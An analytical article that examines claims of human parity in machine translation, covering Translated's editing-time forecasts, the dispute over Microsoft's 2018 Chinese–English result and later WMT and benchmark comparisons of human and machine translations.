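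On 4 December 2025, Trombetti himself said that progress had slowed for the first time since 2010, according to Scaleway's *Insights from ai-PULSE 2025*. He was presenting the correction-time curve at ai-PULSE, a Paris conference run by Scaleway, a cloud company. By Scaleway's account, the curve had flattened, which pushed the projected singularity into the early 2030s. Translated's *Translation and the Limits of Today's AI* (2025), the company's page about the talk, also refers to improvements slowing "even as models grow larger and more expensive".

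The 2025 prediction failed, and Translated's chief executive moved the date to several years past the original 2028 date. The new date is close to what the constant-percentage curve gives. But neither Scaleway nor Translated published the seconds-per-word figures behind the talk, and Translated doesn't seem to have released any series of editing times after 2022 that outsiders could check.

Logrus was therefore right that the line would flatten, at least up to the end of 2025, unless the flattening came from Translated's exclusion of unedited sentences. Whether it was right about the reason is less clear. Its article does describe larger and costlier models that bring smaller gains, but Trombetti blamed the design of the models rather than a lack of data or computing power. Most of today's language models are autoregressive transformers, which write text one small piece (a token) at a time.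 According to Scaleway's summary, he argued that cutting text into tokens creates ambiguity, that these models can't reason and write at the same time, and that they learn only from what humans have already produced. If he is right, a new design could make the line fall again. Trombetti had a new design to promote, since Translated coordinates DVPS, a €29 million EU project meant to overcome these limits.

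When Translated announced Lara 3 in July 2026, it said that training by imitation has "an inherent ceiling" and that the new model also learns by practising and getting feedback from an automatic judge. This addresses one of the weaknesses Trombetti had listed in December. But neither the announcement nor the October entries in Translated's *What's New?* (2026), which record the general release of Lara 3 and its reasoning version, mention singularity or editing times. Translated's *The world's most reliable AI translator* lists outperforming frontier models as the company's milestone for 2026.

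Translated still makes the earlier claim elsewhere on its website. *What Changes for Translators When AI Handles the First Draft* refers to a linear decline lasting over a decade and says that singularity is approaching rapidly. The page is undated, but it compares Lara with GPT-5, so it can't be older than 2025. *Time to Edit (TTE)*, also undated, defines the goal as the point where TTE "approaches zero", which contradicts the company's own one-second floor.

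Trombetti has since become optimistic again. In Pulse 2.0's *Translated*, an interview from after the July launch, he says the challenge "isn't technological anymore" and that he expects to reach language singularity "with our next model". He hopes to achieve it across all major language pairs by 2027 or 2028, close to the original forecast. He describes the goal as "AI-assisted translation" that nobody can distinguish from what top translators produce alone. Read literally, that would include a machine draft that a human has corrected, which is a much easier target than a draft that needs no correction.

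He gave no editing time to support the new date. In the illustration above, the average for 2026 would be about 1.1 seconds on the straight line and 1.6 on the floor curve. If the true figure is near 1.6, the next model would have to save translators more time than all the improvements since 2022 combined to reach one second.

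## What did the dispute over Microsoft's 2018 claim show about declaring parity?

Trombetti's latest goal is a translation that nobody can distinguish from a top translator's. Microsoft announced something similar in 2018, when *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) reported that the company's system translated Chinese news into English as well as professionals did. Microsoft also released the translations and ratings, and within months two groups of researchers had used them to show that the result depended heavily on how the company had set up the test.

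### A tie with one set of human translations

Hassan and colleagues defined a machine as reaching human parity if people's quality scores for its translations of a test set show no statistically significant difference from their scores for human translations. They cautioned that parity in this sense allows for errors and applies only to the test set and human translations used in the comparison.

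The test set contained 2,001 sentences from WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation. Microsoft hired bilingual crowd workers, showed them single sentences in random order, and asked them to rate from 0 to 100 how accurately each English version conveyed the Chinese.

| Translation | Average score |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's best system | 69.0 |
| Professional translation from scratch | 68.5 |
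| Human post-editing of Google Translate | 67.3 |
| Sogou, the best system at WMT 2017 | 62.3 |
| WMT's own human translation | 62.1 |
| Google Translate | 54.1 |

The gap between the first two rows was not significant, so Microsoft declared parity. Its system also scored significantly higher than the other two human translations. But whether a system reaches parity depends heavily on which human translation it is compared with. Sogou's system was statistically tied with WMT's human translation, so by the same definition it had reached parity a year earlier, though both scored well below Microsoft's professional translators.

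The definition has a more basic weakness, because an experiment can miss a real difference. If translators prefer the human version in 55% of their choices, an experiment with 189 choices would detect that preference only about a quarter of the time. Otherwise it would find no significant difference, which the definition counts as parity. Using fewer or less careful raters therefore makes parity easier to claim. To show that two translations are equally good, researchers have to decide in advance how large a gap is negligible, which Microsoft did not do, and then show that the true gap is very probably smaller.

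Even so, the dispute was about whether crowd workers reading isolated sentences would notice the differences that matter. A shortage of data was probably not the main problem, since Microsoft had at least 1,827 scores for each system, enough to distinguish its best system from the post-edited version, which scored 1.7 points lower.

### Whole articles and original Chinese

Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, asked experienced translators to choose the better of Microsoft's best output and the professional translation, or declare a tie. Four translators judged accuracy against the Chinese source, and four judged the fluency of the English alone. Each judged some single sentences and some whole articles.

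| Judgment | Preferred machine | Tie | Preferred human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, single sentences | 49.5% | 9.1% | 41.4% |
| Accuracy, whole articles | 37.0% | 11.0% | 52.0% |
| Fluency, single sentences | 31.7% | 17.3% | 51.0% |
| Fluency, whole articles | 22.0% | 28.5% | 49.5% |

Only the first row shows no significant preference. When professionals judged accuracy one sentence at a time, they too could not tell which version was better, so hiring them was not enough to overturn Microsoft's result on accuracy. Some errors became noticeable only when they read whole articles. In one six-sentence story, the machine translated the name of an app as "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". A reader who sees only one of those sentences has little reason to object to the name.

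A significant result for articles and a non-significant one for sentences do not by themselves prove that context made the difference, and treating them as proof would repeat Microsoft's mistake. But the shift was fairly large. Leaving out ties, translators chose the human version as more accurate 46% of the time for sentences and 58% for articles. If the choices were independent, chance would produce a gap that big in only about one in 75 experiments. The evidence is somewhat weaker than that because pairs of translators judged the same texts, so their choices were not fully independent.

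The other group, Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), found a problem in the test set itself. They pointed out in *Attaining the Unattainable?* that half of the "Chinese" sentences had begun as English news, which WMT had translated into Chinese, so Microsoft's system was translating them back. Translated text, which researchers call translationese, tends to be simpler and more regular than original writing, which should make it easier for a machine to translate. Toral and colleagues had two professional translators and three bilingual language-technology researchers rank the human, Microsoft and Google translations, with the neighbouring source sentences visible. They then converted the rankings into scores, with higher scores indicating better translations.

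| Sentences and raters | Human | Microsoft | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sentences, all raters | 1.59 | 1.23 | Yes |
| Originally English, all raters | 0.77 | 1.06 | No |
| Originally Chinese, all raters | 1.94 | 1.20 | Yes |
| Originally Chinese, professionals | 2.25 | 1.20 | Yes |
| Originally Chinese, non-professionals | 1.32 | 0.94 | No |

With only five raters, the exact scores matter less than the pattern, but Toral and colleagues also found the effect in Microsoft's own ratings. On the sentences originally written in Chinese, the crowd workers had scored the human translation significantly higher than the machine's. The other half of the test was easier to translate and had hidden this difference. Some of the human translations in that half were also poor, with phrases such as "Take a look of the astounding architecture", which made them easier for the machine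 to match.

### Five recommendations, applied to editing time

Two years later the two groups worked together on *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020). They ordered a second professional translation of the Chinese articles from another agency, which edited it heavily for fluency. Professionals who read whole articles preferred the first human translation to the second for accuracy by 64% to 27%, but had no significant preference between the second and the machine translation. In a sample of 150 sentences, one bilingual researcher found at least one error in 81 of the first translator's sentences, 103 of the second's and 118 of the machine's. Professional translations vary widely in quality, so a machine can match one agency's work and still be clearly worse than another's.

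The table sets their five recommendations beside Microsoft's test and Translated's TTE.

| Recommendation | Microsoft, 2018 | TTE |
|---|---|---|
| Use professional translators | No, crowd workers | Yes |
| Evaluate documents, not sentences | No | Mostly: translators work on real documents, though the software times each segment |
| Evaluate fluency as well as accuracy | No, accuracy only | No, one figure covers both |
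| Do not edit the human translations heavily for fluency | No sign that it did | Does not apply, as there is no human version of the same text |
| Use texts originally written in the source language | Half the test set | Unknown |

TTE does best on raters and context, where Microsoft's test was weakest. Its first problem is with the third recommendation. Translators using Matecat see the source beside the draft, and in the 2018 experiment, raters who could see the source were more lenient towards the machine. Translators may therefore accept a stiff but accurate sentence without spending any time editing it. The fourth recommendation assumes that evaluators have a human translation to compare with the machine's, but Translated compares editing times with a general figure for checking a colleague's flawless work.

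The editors also know that they are correcting a machine, which could slow them down if they distrust it or speed them up if they expect less of it. The machine's wording may also influence them, since Läubli and colleagues cite research showing that traces of it survive post-editing. Whenever an editor keeps an awkward phrase because it is already on the screen, TTE falls without any gain in quality. The editors are also asked to finish the job rather than judge which of two translations is better. Translated could avoid much of this by mixing unlabelled drafts from human translators and machines in the same documents, timing the editing of both, and having other translators judge the results.

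In a post on ModernMT, Translated's research centre defends the company's evidence by contrasting its far larger record of professional work with the small samples and amateur raters behind earlier claims. The criticism of amateur raters applies to Microsoft, but the criticism of small samples better fits Google's 2016 announcement. A larger sample also doesn't correct for the influence of the machine's wording or for gradual changes in translators or texts. In the Microsoft dispute, for example, 200 judgments of whole articles revealed a difference in accuracy that thousands of crowd workers' scores had not. The same post recommends blind side-by-side comparison by humans for choosing between MT systems, which would also be a sound way to compare machines with translators.

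Like Microsoft's, a second parity result did not hold up under a later evaluation. At WMT 2018, raters scored an English–Czech system significantly above the human translation, although the organisers warned against calling this parity. In 2019, WMT switched to texts originally written in the source language and gave raters the surrounding document. Läubli and colleagues report that the human translation then scored significantly higher than the same system.

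### How human translations ranked in 2025 and 2026

Machine translation has improved greatly since then, and human translations no longer always win, even in better tests. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports an evaluation that used professional annotators, whole documents and texts originally written in the source language. The human translation came first or statistically tied for first in only six of 15 language pairs, and at least one machine did significantly better in the other nine. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system overall.

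This is much stronger evidence than Microsoft had, because the test follows most of the recommendations that came out of the dispute. It shows that machines can beat the human translations that WMT commissioned. It is unclear whether those were as good as a top professional's, since the quality of translations from two agencies differed widely in 2020.

Results also varied by type of text. Transcribed speech was the hardest, probably because of speech recognition errors, and literary text was, surprisingly, the easiest. However, the English literary sample was two chapters of an amateur story from a fan fiction site. The organisers had also deliberately chosen difficult news, speech and social media texts, but had too little literary material to do the same.

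*In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) recalculated the results of the 2026 WMT evaluation from the released ratings, covering 16 language pairs and 44 systems, with the human translations counted as systems. Human translation from scratch came first. Human post-editing came eighth when every segment counted equally and second when every document did, so even the ranking of human translations depends on the averaging method.

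The texts, languages and human translators had changed since the previous year, and WMT (2026) used a new contrastive form of rating, in which annotators see competing translations together, so the result does not show that machines got worse. The ranking is also rough, because human translations existed for only six of the 16 language pairs: English into German, Estonian, Icelandic and Japanese, Czech into German, and Chinese into Japanese. The human lead may be small. Human translations made from scratch averaged 83.7 points out of 100 on one set of segments, and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged about 82.7 on a different, larger set.

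Kanojia and colleagues had entered the evaluation themselves, choosing the most promising of several models' translations for each document. On the same segments, their entry trailed human translation from scratch by 14.3 points for speech and 3.6 for everything else. For software text they found practically no gap, with a plausible range from 2.6 points behind the human to 3.0 ahead. Reporting that range is better than declaring a tie because it lets readers decide whether three points matter.

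Automatic scoring cannot yet replace these human judgments. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes an AI judge that ranked human post-editing at or near the top in every language pair that included it, but ranked human translation from scratch only in the middle. One explanation from its developers is that such judges give higher scores to translations that stay close to the structure of the source, as post-edited machine output does.

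The difficulty of the texts matters as much as the raters. *North Small Translate* (2026), a report on a translation model from the AI company Cohere, describes an older WMT test as mostly "solved" by the best systems and significantly easier than the 2026 one. For *Last Translation Benchmark*, Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) asked contributors for examples that most leading systems mistranslate. When translating "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record" into Czech, Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used a word for female nurses. On 911 especially hard examples, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed about 44% and GPT-5.6 Sol about 34%. Human translations had a near-perfect score, but this isn't evidence that humans translate better, because the benchmark accepts only examples whose human translation passes, and ordinary text has far fewer such difficulties.

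A smaller experiment with the same material is more relevant to parity. Bilingual annotators first scored translations without help, giving the human versions 81.4 and Gemini's 77.0. After reading notes that explained what could go wrong in each example, they gave 90.8 and 68.1. The gap grew from about four points to nearly 23, although the translations had not changed. Contributors wrote both the notes and the human translations, which may have inflated the second gap. Still, people who know both languages can overlook serious errors until someone points them out.

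### Lara against other systems and against translators

Translated has compared Lara with human translators at least once. In that test, Lara and two groups of Translated's professionals translated the same chats, reviews and product descriptions. One group came from the middle of the company's rankings and the other from the top 1%. The humans worked without machine translation, and other professionals then marked errors without knowing who or what had produced each version.

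This design addresses several objections to TTE, since it includes real human translations, hides their origin and has reviewers assess quality directly. It also separates typical professionals from the best ones, which neither Microsoft nor WMT did. But Translated published the results as a chart of errors per thousand words, without giving the languages involved or the number of texts or reviewers, so outsiders can't tell how certain the differences are. The company did not claim to have reached language singularity.

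Its other comparisons are between machines. In the first, the systems translated 300 business sentences into nine languages, and three professionals judged each translation. A translation passed if at least two of them considered it suitable for professional use. Lara's translations passed 65% of the time, and those of Google Translate, DeepL and GPT-4o passed between 54% and 58% of the time.

Lara 3 did better in a larger test covering 21 languages. Translated gives these shares of translations that at least two of three professionals rated accurate:

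| System | Rated accurate |
|---|---|
| Lara 3 | 82% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 80% |
| DeepL | 73% |
| Google Translate | 66% |

The lead is large over DeepL and Google but small over the two general-purpose models. The test covered 16,800 translations. If that is the total for all five systems, each had 3,360, and a two-point difference is barely more than chance would easily produce. Elsewhere on the same page, the company describes the 82% as "perfect", a stronger word than "accurate". The general texts came from WMT's 2025 test, which had been public for months, so any of the newer models might have trained on them.

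The systems ranked very differently on the *Last Translation Benchmark*. Lara passed about 2% of the hard examples, far behind Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol, even though contributors had not set out to defeat it. The version tested was probably older than Lara 3, which did not reach general release until October. The result suggests that a model can translate business text well and still lack the general knowledge needed to infer that two record-holders in a men's race are men.

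No human translators took part in the Lara 3 comparison, so its 82% score doesn't show how far it is from human quality. Professionals would not score 100% either. In the 2020 study, more than half of a good professional's sentences contained at least one error. Lara 3 would be well behind top translators if they passed 95% of the time under Translated's rules, but it would already have caught up if they passed 80% of the time. Translated could measure their pass rate by adding its top translators' work to the same blind test.
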